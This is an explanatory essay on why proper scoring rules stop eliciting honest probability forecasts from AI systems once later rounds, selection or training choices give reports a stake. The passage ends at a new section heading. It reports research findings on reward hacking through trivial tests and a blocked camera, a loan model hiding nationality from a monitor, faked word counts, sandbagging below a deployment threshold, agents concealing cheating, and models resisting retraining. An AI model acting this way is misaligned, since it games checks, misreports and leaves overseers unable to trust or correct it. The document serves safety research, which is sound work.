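# Eliciting honest forecasts from AI systems that anticipate future rounds of scoring

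## Why a scoring rule rewards honesty in one round, and when later rounds undo it

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. A scoring rule is a formula that grades the forecast once the outcome is known. Weather services, forecasting tournaments and economists have used scoring rules for decades, both to find out who forecasts well and to give forecasters a reason to say what they think. Developers of AI systems now use them to compare models and to train them by reinforcement learning on questions whose outcomes are already known.

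Under a suitable scoring rule, a forecaster provably gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. This makes honesty its best choice, provided that nothing else it values depends on what it states. A person who answers one question for one payment roughly meets this condition, but an AI system that forecasts every day may not, because whether anyone consults it again depends on its record.

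A forecaster's *belief*, q, is the probability it assigns to an event, and its *report*, r, is the probability it states. The forecast is honest when r equals q.

### One forecast, one score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that a forecaster could start "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will score than what the weather will be. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. They also describe how Leonard Savage used such rules in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, then characterised all such rules for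 outcomes of any kind.

For a single yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared gap between the reported probability r and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. (Brier's original score adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it is twice as large and runs from 0 to 2.) Some authors treat the score as a penalty, and others flip the sign to make it a reward. Here the reward is −(r − x)², so higher is better and zero is perfect.

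A forecaster with belief q expects the event with probability q, so its expected reward from reporting r is

−q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r² = −q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

The first term on the right reflects how uncertain the event is, and the report doesn't affect it. The second is the expected score lost by misreporting, so only an honest report maximizes the expected score. With a belief of 0.60, an honest report has an expected score of −0.24, compared with −0.25 for a report of 0.70 and −0.33 for a report of 0.90.

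A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if stating one's belief gives a higher expected score than any other report, and merely *proper* if another report can tie with it but none can beat it. The other standard example is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but a forecaster that gives an event probability 0 loses an infinite amount if the event happens. Under the natural-log version, reporting 0.70 when one believes 0.60 lowers the expected score by about 0.023.

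Many scoring rules that look sensible fail to reward honesty. The linear score, for example, is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, rather than the logarithm of that probability. Gneiting and Raftery show that it is improper, despite its intuitive appeal. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.60 chance expects a score of 0.52 from reporting that honestly and 0.60 from claiming certainty, so anyone who thinks an event is more likely than not maximizes their expected score by reporting 100 per cent.

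Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, point out that the theory of strictly proper scoring rules assumes a forecaster with one precise belief who maximises expected utility. A meteorologist who honestly puts the chance of rain tomorrow "somewhere between 50 and 70 per cent" has no single number to report. The guarantee of honesty also doesn't cover risk-averse forecasters, who can gain by shading their reports towards 0.5 to avoid the worst scores. Both problems can arise even in a single round. The calculations below assume a precise belief and indifference to risk.

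### Adding a future

A *myopic* forecaster maximises only the score of its present forecast, while a *forward-looking* forecaster also counts the rewards it expects from later rounds. Ban (2018) states in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* that proper scoring rules make truth-telling optimal for myopic forecasters, but often not for forecasters who weigh all the consequences of their reports.

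To see how, put everything the forecaster expects to gain after the present score into one function of its report, V(r), the *continuation value*. It might stand for future earnings, or for the chance of further work. Leaving out the term that the report cannot change, the forecaster now maximises

−(r − q)² + V(r).

Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(r − q) + V′(r) = 0, or

r = q + V′(r)/2.

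The best report is the belief plus half the slope of the continuation value. (This holds so long as V does not curve upwards faster than the score curves down, and so long as the answer lies between 0 and 1. A forecaster that the formula would send to 1.05 stops at 1.)

If V(r) = 0.2r, each extra percentage point in the report adds 0.002 to later rewards. The best report exceeds the belief by half the slope, or 0.1, so a forecaster who believes 0.60 reports 0.70. This lowers the expected score by 0.01 and raises later rewards by 0.02. Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, also uses a linear term to model an AI that prefers to sound optimistic. That AI maximises its expected reward plus a bias proportional to the forecast.

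Even a slight slope in V makes some misreport worthwhile, because a small misreport loses an expected score equal to its square but brings a gain proportional to its size. In the example, moving the report from 0.60 to 0.61 loses 0.0001 and gains 0.002. If V were a hundred times flatter, the loss from that misreport would exceed the gain, but a misreport a hundred times smaller would still be worthwhile. The expected score has zero slope at the honest report, so any nonzero slope in V there moves the best report away from it.

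The log score is distorted in the same way but by a different amount. The report becomes r = q + r(1 − r)V′(r), so the same V moves the report from 0.60 to about 0.646. The distortion is smaller than under the Brier score because the log score curves more sharply. But a unit of log score and a unit of Brier score may not be worth the same to the forecaster, so the comparison is little help in choosing between the rules.

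Forecasts can be distorted more when V jumps than when it slopes smoothly. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who receive a score and also have a stake in the decision that follows from their forecast. In its running example, a small-town mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the forecast chance of rain is low enough, and will otherwise rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so V is flat except for a jump at the mayor's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.65 and the booking is worth 0.05 to the forecaster (the numbers are illustrative). A forecaster who believes 0.60 gains nothing by reporting 0.61, but reporting 0.65 lowers the expected score by 0.0025 and brings in 0.05. The forecaster will report 0.65 for any belief between about 0.43 and 0.65. Ban calls such schemes "locally truthful", meaning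 that small departures from the truth lose but a sufficiently big lie may win.

Honesty is optimal at a belief q exactly when V(r) − V(q) is at most (r − q)² for every other report r, so checking the slope at q is not enough. If V does not depend on the forecaster's belief, honesty is optimal for every belief only when V is constant. To see why, divide the distance d between any two reports into n equal steps. The condition lets V rise by at most (d/n)² per step, and so by at most d²/n in total, which approaches zero as n grows. V can vary with the report and still preserve honesty if it also depends on the belief. If the later rewards are highest after an honest report, they and the current score both favor honesty.

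### Raising the stakes, or cancelling them

An obvious response is to give the present score more weight by multiplying it by k, which changes the formula to r = q + V′(r)/(2k). In the worked example, the report falls from 0.70 to 0.61 with k = 10 and to 0.601 with k = 100. The misreport shrinks but never reaches zero. Where V jumps, the largest worthwhile misreport shrinks more slowly, with the square root of k, so a tenfold increase in the banquet-hall case cuts it from 0.22 to 0.07. Boutilier's general bounds have the same square-root form, with misreports shrinking as the expected score becomes more sharply curved.

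Scaling also works only if V stays fixed as the score grows. If the later rewards are scores under the same rule, multiplying every score by ten multiplies V by ten too, so the forecaster's incentives stay the same.

If the designer knows V, subtracting it from the payment fully restores the incentive to report honestly. Boutilier proves that every proper scheme for a self-interested expert amounts to an ordinary proper score minus the expert's own stake in what the report brings about. When the designer knows only upper and lower limits on that stake, some incentive to misreport can remain, which Boutilier can bound but not remove. For an AI system whose interest in later rounds emerged from training, even those limits would be guesses.

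A small gain in score can reward a large distortion in the forecast. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives an example from a forecasting tournament that used an improper rule, where moving a forecast from 60 to 75 per cent improved the score by only 12 per cent. The paper predicts that strong optimisation pressure would lead forecasters to find and exploit many such patterns. Training an AI system on scores applies this kind of pressure. A system that optimises only roughly might still never find a gain as small as the 0.01 in the worked example, so whether a particular model responds to a particular incentive has to be tested by experiment.

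### When looking ahead does no harm

Foresight alone does not make a forecaster misreport. Suppose a lone forecaster gives a probability on Monday, Wednesday and Friday for an event that resolves on Saturday, and then receives the plain sum of its three Brier scores. On Monday it believes the probability is 0.60, and it expects the news to move its belief to either 0.90 or 0.30 by Friday, with even odds. Its best Monday report is still 0.60, however far ahead it plans. That report affects only Monday's score, so V does not vary with r, its slope is zero, and the formula gives r = q.

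The argument assumes that the Monday report affects only its own score, and not what the forecaster learns later, which questions it gets, how much weight each score carries, or whether the event happens. Under that assumption, even an impatient forecaster reports honestly if the payment dates are fixed in advance, because discounting then multiplies each score by a constant. Payments can also make use of a forecaster's foresight. In *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, Chambers and Lambert (2021) design payments under which a forecaster's strict best response is to reveal its initial belief and the information it expects to receive, and then to reveal that information as it arrives. The payments depend only on the reports and the outcome.

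Ban gives a simple example of how a later round can remove the incentive to be honest. An expert and the public both want to predict a number. Every signal is off by the same unknown amount, upwards or downwards with even odds, so anyone who sees two different signals can average them to get the exact answer. The expert gets a signal on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, the expert gets another on Tuesday, and the answer comes out on Wednesday. The expert earns only the improvement each report makes on the public forecast, as in a market scoring rule. If the expert reports honestly on Sunday, the public has an even chance of knowing the answer on Monday, which would leave the expert nothing to improve on Tuesday. If the expert stays quiet, the expert has a 75 per cent chance of being the one to announce the answer on Tuesday. Under the log score, and almost any other, the expert therefore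 does better by not telling the truth on Sunday. Paying the expert the sum of the scores instead removes this reason for silence, because the Tuesday score no longer depends on what the public knew beforehand.

Looking ahead does harm, then, only where the report makes a difference to payoffs beyond its own score. It can do so in six main ways:

- Other forecasters read the report and update on it, which changes what the first one can earn later.
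- The report affects whether anyone selects this forecaster again.
- The scorer compares the report with a later forecast instead of the outcome.
- The reward arrives sooner under one outcome than under the other.
- The scorer pools many forecasts into one grade, so that each report alters what the others are worth.
- The forecast influences the event.

The fourth item fits less well than the rest because the report does not change when the forecaster is scored. An impatient forecaster gives extra weight to its score under whichever outcome would be scored earlier, which shifts its best report just as a sloping V would. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) found strong evidence in forecasting-tournament data that people adjust their predictions in response, which suggests that these effects occur in practice. On the last item, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary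 Prediction* (2022) shows that strictly proper rules fail under two different classes of models, and that the best report can vary widely from one rule to the next.

Removing an AI system's foresight also has a drawback. Arun imagines a system that was rewarded in training soon after each answer. Asked in August about a November election, it produces polished reasoning that would please a grader that day but that the election doesn't bear out. Without foresight, the system has no incentive to protect distant rewards, but it also has no incentive to be right about November.

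### What it means for an AI system to believe 60 per cent

All of these formulas contain a q, but it is not obvious what q refers to when the forecaster is an AI model. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider whether a degree of belief is a real internal state that helps cause behaviour (the mentalist reading) or a number that an observer infers from a pattern of choices (the behaviourist reading). They argue that researchers who ascribe confidence to language models generally intend the mentalist reading, and that such states plausibly exist, though the evidence is inconclusive.

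They also describe three ways of measuring a model's confidence, each of which has a problem. Researchers can ask the model for a number, but the model chooses its words partly at random and might have given a different one. They can ask the question a hundred times and count the answers, but the count depends on the sampling settings the user chooses. Or they can read the probability the model assigns to the word "True", but it is unclear how the probability of a word relates to the claim. Researchers can also examine the network's internal representations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria that a representation must meet to usefully count as a belief, and allows that language models may contain none that meet them.

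The behaviourist reading, which defines q as the probability the model would state if only the present score counted, is mostly adequate for designing a scoring scheme. However, one report is not enough to determine q. A report of 0.70 is equally consistent with a belief of 0.70 and no continuation value, or a belief of 0.60 and V(r) = 0.2r. Distinguishing these cases requires changing the later rewards while keeping the question and the evidence the same.

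A good track record does not show that a model is honest either, because a forecast can be honest without being accurate, or accurate without being honest. A model that believes an event has a probability of 0.60 and reports 0.60 is honest even if such events happen only 30 per cent of the time. A model could also be well calibrated, so that events it puts at 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time, by imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street find that researchers in the field already acknowledge this possibility. If a model's beliefs are all ten percentage points too low and an incentive raises every report by ten points, the errors cancel and its calibration looks perfect, even though every report misstates its belief.

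## Training a forecaster so that only the present score counts

The developer of an AI forecaster sets its rewards and can try to ensure that nothing of value follows the score. The usual method is reinforcement learning on questions that have already resolved. The model makes a forecast, the developer immediately scores it against the known outcome, and training makes better-scoring behaviour more common. If every question stands alone and its outcome is fixed, the continuation value V is flat and a proper scoring rule rewards honesty. Even then, the training algorithm may optimise something other than the score, and the model may develop goals that nobody rewarded.

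### From a news story to an update

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) turn news stories into yes-or-no questions about what happened next. One asks whether the Trump administration will announce that it is ending or suspending its 50 per cent tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The forecast date is 15 January, so the model is given only articles published by then. A separate system uses later articles to record the outcome as 1 or 0. It has no access to the forecast, so the forecast's persuasiveness can't raise its score.

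The model then answers the question eight times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the eight lines of reasoning differ, and often the probabilities do too. The scoring rule grades each final probability, and that grade is the whole reward. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose there were only three answers, with forecasts of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 for an event that did not happen. Their Brier rewards are −0.01, −0.04 and −0.16, which average −0.07, so they differ from the average by +0.06, +0.03 and −0.09. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the reasoning behind 0.10 and 0.20 more likely and the reasoning behind 0.40 less likely.

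A single update always pushes the forecast towards certainty, because the best-scoring forecast on any one question is zero if the event did not happen and one if it did. Training favours honest forecasts only across many questions. If 20 per cent of the events that look alike to the model happen, the upward and downward pushes balance at a forecast of 0.20.

Subtracting the group average preserves that balance. But the original form of the algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which disturbs it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that this division can change the report that training moves the model towards, because it gives less weight to outcomes under which the scores vary more.

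When a model's reports on a yes-or-no question cluster tightly around r, the spread of their Brier scores is proportional to 1 − r if the event happens and to r if it does not. After division by this spread, training moves the model towards a report whose odds are the odds of its belief multiplied by the odds of its current report. If the model believes the probability is 0.60 and reports 0.60, both odds are 1.5, so the target odds are 2.25, a probability of 0.69. Once the model reports 0.69, the target moves to 0.77, and it keeps moving towards certainty.

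Ye and colleagues saw this in practice. When they trained models with the division, the forecasts became too extreme and both the Brier and log scores got worse, though the models picked the right outcome about as often as before. So a forecaster with no future rounds to anticipate can still learn to misreport, even when it is trained on a strictly proper rule. Judging such a scheme therefore requires examining the training update as well as the scoring rule.

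Smaller engineering choices matter for the same reason. Turtel and colleagues leave out a common penalty for straying from the original model, since it would favour some reports for reasons unrelated to accuracy. But they clip probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 to keep the log score finite, so training gives the model no incentive to distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million.

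### Five proper rules, five forecasters

In theory, the best report is the same under every strictly proper scoring rule, so it shouldn't matter which one the developer uses as the reward. Turtel and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained it five times on the same 7,076 questions, changing only the rule, and tested each version on 965 other questions.

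Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability p given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and two rules from the beta family, which let the designer choose where on the probability scale errors are penalized most. Beta(2,8) puts most of the penalty at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) puts it near 0.5. In the table, the Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better. A token is a word or part of one.

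| Rule used as reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

Every version beat the untrained model, but the versions differed noticeably. The Beta(8,8) version wrote about seven times as much as the spherical one and ended up nearly as badly calibrated as the model before training. The same report is best under every rule, but the rules penalize a given error by different amounts, and 200 training steps are too few for the effect of that difference to disappear.

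Some of the ranking is luck. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662). The models differed more consistently in the kind of error they made. In a statistical breakdown of the scores, the Brier-trained models used more relevant information, while the log-trained models had less bias and less random noise. The runs used one base model and one set of news questions, and the settings weren't tuned separately for each rule, so the results don't establish which rule is best. They do show that two versions of a model can give different probabilities on the same evidence without either having any incentive to lie.

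The shape of the rule also determines how well it resists later rewards. Each of these rules has a weight, w(r), which measures how sharply the expected score falls as the report moves away from the belief. The best report for a forward-looking forecaster is

r = q + V′(r)/w(r).

For the Brier reward, the weight is 2 everywhere, which gives the earlier formula r = q + V′(r)/2. For Beta(8,8), the weight at 0.5 is more than a thousand times the weight at 0.1, so a forecaster with a belief of 0.1 could misreport substantially for a very small later reward. Only 28.5 per cent of the test events happened, so many honest forecasts should be low, where errors reduce the reward very little under this rule. This probably also explains the rule's poor calibration. Designers who expect some leakage from later rounds should avoid rules that are nearly flat where most of their forecasts will fall.

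### Several forecasts of one event

AlphaBet, a system built by Ye and colleagues, trains a model to return to a question as the news changes, as real forecasters do. At each of several dates before an event resolves, the model searches an archive containing only articles available by that date and reads what it finds. It can also run calculations before reporting a probability for each possible outcome. Each report gets its own Brier score against the final outcome. The training set has 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, which yield 3,965 dated forecasting tasks. All the events came after the release of the base model, GLM-4.5-Air, so the model cannot have memorised the answers.

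Training on several dates per event lowered the model's Brier score (on the scale from 0 to 2) from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. Training on only one date per event gave a score of 0.668 on the first benchmark. Using several dates helped most for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed.

Ye and colleagues also separated two kinds of forecasting error: missing available evidence, and turning the evidence found into the wrong probability. They froze the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, and had several models forecast from each set. The trained model's articles improved the score by 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. So most of the gain came from better probabilities, and a smaller part from better searching. Only errors in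 turning evidence into a probability could indicate dishonesty, but they also include ordinary errors of judgement.

A model that forecasts the same event on Monday, Wednesday and Friday could in principle accept a worse score on Monday to get a better one on Friday. In the best-performing version of AlphaBet, the model cannot do this, because it starts afresh at each date and never sees its Monday report again. Another version keeps a notebook of evidence and beliefs that carries over between dates, so Monday's output does affect Friday's forecast, but the training update for Monday still uses only Monday's score. The notebook version did slightly worse (0.630), perhaps because the model isn't rewarded for writing notes that help it later. Ye and colleagues leave rewarding such notes to future work.

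Adding it would probably not lead the model to misstate probabilities. All the scores depend on the same outcome, and the notebook must agree with the forecast under the training rules, so a false report on Monday would leave the model with worse notes on Wednesday. V would vary with the report but would normally be highest when the report is honest.

### How later rewards get in

Reinforcement learning usually adds up reward over an *episode*, a stretch of behaviour that may include many actions. If the rewards are R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, the algorithm maximises the expected value of

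R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the present reward counts. With any higher value, training reinforces a forecast for whatever good it does in the rest of the episode. In the earlier example, V(r) = 0.2r moved a belief of 0.60 to a report of 0.70. If that reward arrives one round later, a discount factor of 0.9 gives a report of 0.69, and a discount factor of 0.5 gives 0.65. Splitting the episode so that each forecast stands alone gives 0.60.

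A developer can block this route and still accidentally reward foresight through the choice of which model to keep. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with very small learning systems. In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, and its loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of the numbers makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. A learner that does this is misreporting, because it adds at least 0.25 to its expected loss now in exchange for an easier target later.

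Ordinary training passed the test because each update responded only to the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often began to sacrifice present accuracy. Each update still responded only to the current error, but learners that happened to make their own future task easier scored better when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

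In a second test, the learner played a game against its own previous move, in which cooperating lowered its current reward by 0.5 and raised its next reward by 1. The inner algorithm had a discount factor of zero, so the learner should never have cooperated. It sometimes did, even when the outer loop used the reward from only one step. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, which raises its current reward, so selection favours it. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, was tested with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A discount factor of zero therefore does not guarantee that a learner will maximise only its present reward.

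As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners among copies of the environment, so that when one gave up present reward, the benefit went to whichever learner came next. This reduced the behaviour almost to normal levels in both small tests, but it did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further. The experiments are six years old, and the learner in the second test had a single adjustable number. They show that selection can produce forward-looking behaviour, but give little evidence of how often it does so in large language models.

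Ye and colleagues chose among saved versions of AlphaBet by their performance on a separate set of events that had already closed. No version could make those events easier to forecast, so the choice gave no advantage to a version that tried. If a company instead keeps whichever version has the best live record over six months, and forecasts in January can affect the questions that arrive in March, the choice could favor a version that makes later questions easier.

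### A stake that nobody put there

Discounted rewards and selection are both part of the training set-up, so a developer can find them in the code or the company's procedures. The developer can then estimate V and either remove it or, as Boutilier proposed, subtract it from the payment. The problem is harder when a model acquires an interest in later rounds through generalisation, in which what it learned in training carries over to new situations.

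In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes examine this possibility for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They suppose that it learns from historical data, in which its answers had no effect on anything. A model that optimises only its present forecast fits such data perfectly, but so does one that maximises its total accuracy over all the forecasts it will ever make, or one that minimises its total error. The three would behave differently in use. The model that maximises total accuracy would favour answers that bring it a rapid stream of easy questions, while the one that minimises total error would have an incentive to discourage questions.

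Rubi and Johannes think it at least plausible that training produces the myopic version by default. Stating an estimated probability takes fewer steps than estimating it and then working out which statement would score best, and under a proper scoring rule the extra steps don't improve the score in training. But a reply beneath their post concedes that training does not push models towards myopia either. The argument from simplicity is reasonable but not proof, and it is weaker for models that have already learned habits of long-range planning from other training.

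Such a model might also expect its developers to retrain it if they are dissatisfied, and prefer to stay as it is. On resolved questions that are scored immediately, its best way to avoid retraining would be to score well, which requires reporting honestly. Its training record would therefore look just like a myopic forecaster's. The two would behave differently only later, perhaps on a question about 2030, where the developers will judge the answer long before they know the outcome.

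Rubi and Johannes argue that even a strictly myopic model, which cares only about today's forecast, might make tomorrow's question easier. It might reason that its past and future copies think as it does, so making tomorrow's question easier is evidence that yesterday's copy made today's question easier. The learners that kept cooperating in the second test of Krueger and colleagues benefited from the same correlation, though they did no reasoning.

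A developer cannot tell the size or direction of a stake like this from the training code, and so has to look for it by experiment.

### Foresight from an overseer instead of from outcomes

Cutting off later rewards also discourages useful foresight, such as checking months before an election which polls are reliable. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), proposes myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval as a way to keep some of that foresight.

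Where ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the present reward plus the discounted sum of later ones, MONA maximises only

immediate reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the agent's present step will be, made after the agent takes the step but without seeing what it leads to. The update for that step uses only this estimate and nothing that happens afterwards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

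Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same rewards at each step. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that was rewarded for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward rose while its code failed proper held-out tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. In another environment, a simple grid world, the ordinarily trained agent learned to push a block in front of the camera monitoring it so it could collect a reward twice. The MONA agent pushed one block into the hole, as intended.

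The loan test is the closest to forecasting. The model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey the nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationality on otherwise identical applications, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model performed about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and the switch did not affect its performance.

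A forecaster that writes notes for its later self is in much the same position. If training rewarded AlphaBet's notes according to the scores of later forecasts, and also penalised certain contents, the model might learn to write notes that convey more to itself than to a human reader. Its stated reasons could then become misleading even if its probabilities stayed honest.

The method works only while approval doesn't depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided next, the hidden signals came back, because the model's first step now earned reward by influencing the copy. They warn that a prediction market could fail as an overseer for a similar reason. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would expect the agent to do well, so the price would reward the agent for using it.

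A forecaster loses nothing on the probability itself under MONA. The proper score is an immediate reward, and the forecast cannot influence how the question resolves, so the probability needs no approval from the overseer. Approval would do harm, because if the overseer rated optimistic forecasts higher, the forecaster would report higher probabilities, just as it does when a later reward favors them. The overseer should rate the searches and the notes, and only the scoring rule should be used to reward the probability.

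This training can discourage useful research whose value the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 partly through a move that baffled experts at the time. An overseer would have rated that move a blunder, and a MONA agent would have learned to avoid it. Similarly, a forecasting agent might discover that an obscure shipping register predicts sanctions months ahead, but it will stop consulting the register if the overseer sees no point in it. In the grid world, lower-quality approval made the fully myopic agent less reliable. Training the agent on rewards from a few more steps ahead restored good performance without necessarily bringing the cheating back. The designer can adjust the number of steps, but has to know roughly how many a harmful plan would take.

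MONA also leaves some incentives in place. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that a model with a character of its own may pursue plans that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. MONA keeps training from giving the model a stake in later outcomes but does not remove one it already has.

### Paying for stated confidence

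A related line of work uses proper scores to make models honest about their own answers. In most training on mathematics or factual questions, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence, s, and pay

c − (s − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. This combination might seem risky, since the surest way to be well calibrated is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state zero confidence. They prove that it doesn't pay. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), which equals p². That rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and an honest confidence.

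The proof depends on the scoring rule being bounded. If the natural log score replaced the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would get 0. A model would do better to be wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right. The proof also depends on the relative weights. If a correct answer were worth only half a point, a model would do better to be wrong on purpose even under the Brier score whenever its best answer had less than an even chance.

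On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, Damani and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after training with their method, with almost the same accuracy (63.0 and 62.1 per cent). On unfamiliar kinds of question, the error was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with their method, which is still large, though the untrained model's was 0.40.

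During training, admitting doubt brings the model no later penalty, because the episode ends with the answer. It can bring one once people use the stated confidence. If a service passes every answer with confidence below 70 per cent to a rival model, or if the developer collects the doubtful answers for retraining, a stated confidence of 69 per cent has consequences that 70 per cent does not. A model that cared about either consequence would face the same kind of jump in V as the forecaster with a relative in the banquet business.

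### Paying for admissions

OpenAI has tried the more direct approach of rewarding a model for reporting its own misconduct. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, after the main answer, in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader rewards this confession only for honesty, and the result never changes the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task and admits it therefore keeps the reward for the task and earns another for the admission.

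OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average across those tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4 per cent of the time. In another experiment, a weak grader scored both the main answer and the confession. The model learned to fool the grader in the main answer, for instance by writing false word counts after its sentences, but its confessions became more accurate as training went on.

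Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by comparing the odds. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader with a cheat. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. But a model that has cheated can usually show how it did so, and if the grader accepts a true admission more than half the time, admitting the cheat has a higher expected reward than trying to deceive again. The argument holds only if the truth is easy to demonstrate. One reader of the post objected that when misconduct is hard for a human to notice, a confession that denies any misconduct may be as hard to check as the original work. The model might then learn to confess only what a human inspector would have found.

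Separating the rewards only protects the model from losing reward for what it confesses. OpenAI promises that nothing in a confession counts against the model during training, but it also presents confessions as a tool for monitoring, which is of little use unless someone acts on the results. Developers who read that a model has been cheating will presumably fix the task, change the training data or train a replacement, so a confession still affects what happens to the model later. This gives a model that aims to avoid retraining a reason not to confess, but makes no difference to one that aims only for reward.

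One result is weak evidence for that worry. In most of the tests reported by Barak and colleagues, training made models more likely to admit misconduct explicitly. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, where confessions seemed to get worse after training. In this test, the model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the failures, it admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the threshold. The researchers class these as borderline cases, and the model may have left out the motive as unimportant. Still, a designer of repeated scoring would most want to know the motive, because it shows whether the model was acting for the sake of a later round.

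More recent evidence comes from coding agents that had not necessarily had any such training. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined 44 model versions on tasks where the tests conflicted with the instructions. After correcting for errors in the automatic count, it estimates that the final report mentioned the conflict in about 83 per cent of honest runs and about 51 per cent of runs in which the agent cheated. An honest agent has good reason to mention a faulty test, because the fault explains why its code fails, whereas an agent that cheated would come close to admitting it by mentioning the test. By the uncorrected count, disclosure in honest runs rose from 55 per cent in versions released before July 2026 to 87 per cent in later ones. The gap between honest and cheating runs does not show why the cheating agents said less, and fear of retraining is only one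 possible explanation.

Another design gives the reporter its own weights, separate from those of the model it reports on. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts this reporter, an honest persona, in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore cannot alter the main model, whereas confession training changes the weights that produce both the answer and the confession. This removes one way for an admission to change the model's other behaviour, but the developers still read the report and can retrain the main model because of it.

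Confessions are also harder to verify when they concern forecasts. A model that has rigged a test can point to the line of code that did it, but a model that believes 0.60 and reports 0.70 has no comparable evidence, so a grader looking at that single forecast cannot tell a true confession of misreporting from a false one. The argument that the truth is easier to prove than a lie therefore applies least to the small misreports that later rewards encourage.

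## When several forecasters revise one shared forecast

A forecaster working alone gains nothing by withholding information, because nobody else can use it first. But suppose Alice and Bob take turns revising a shared forecast, and each earns money for improving on the previous estimate. If Alice reveals information, Bob can build on it before her next turn, so she may prefer to wait or to mislead him. The strength of this incentive depends mostly on how her evidence combines with his.

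### Paying for the change in score

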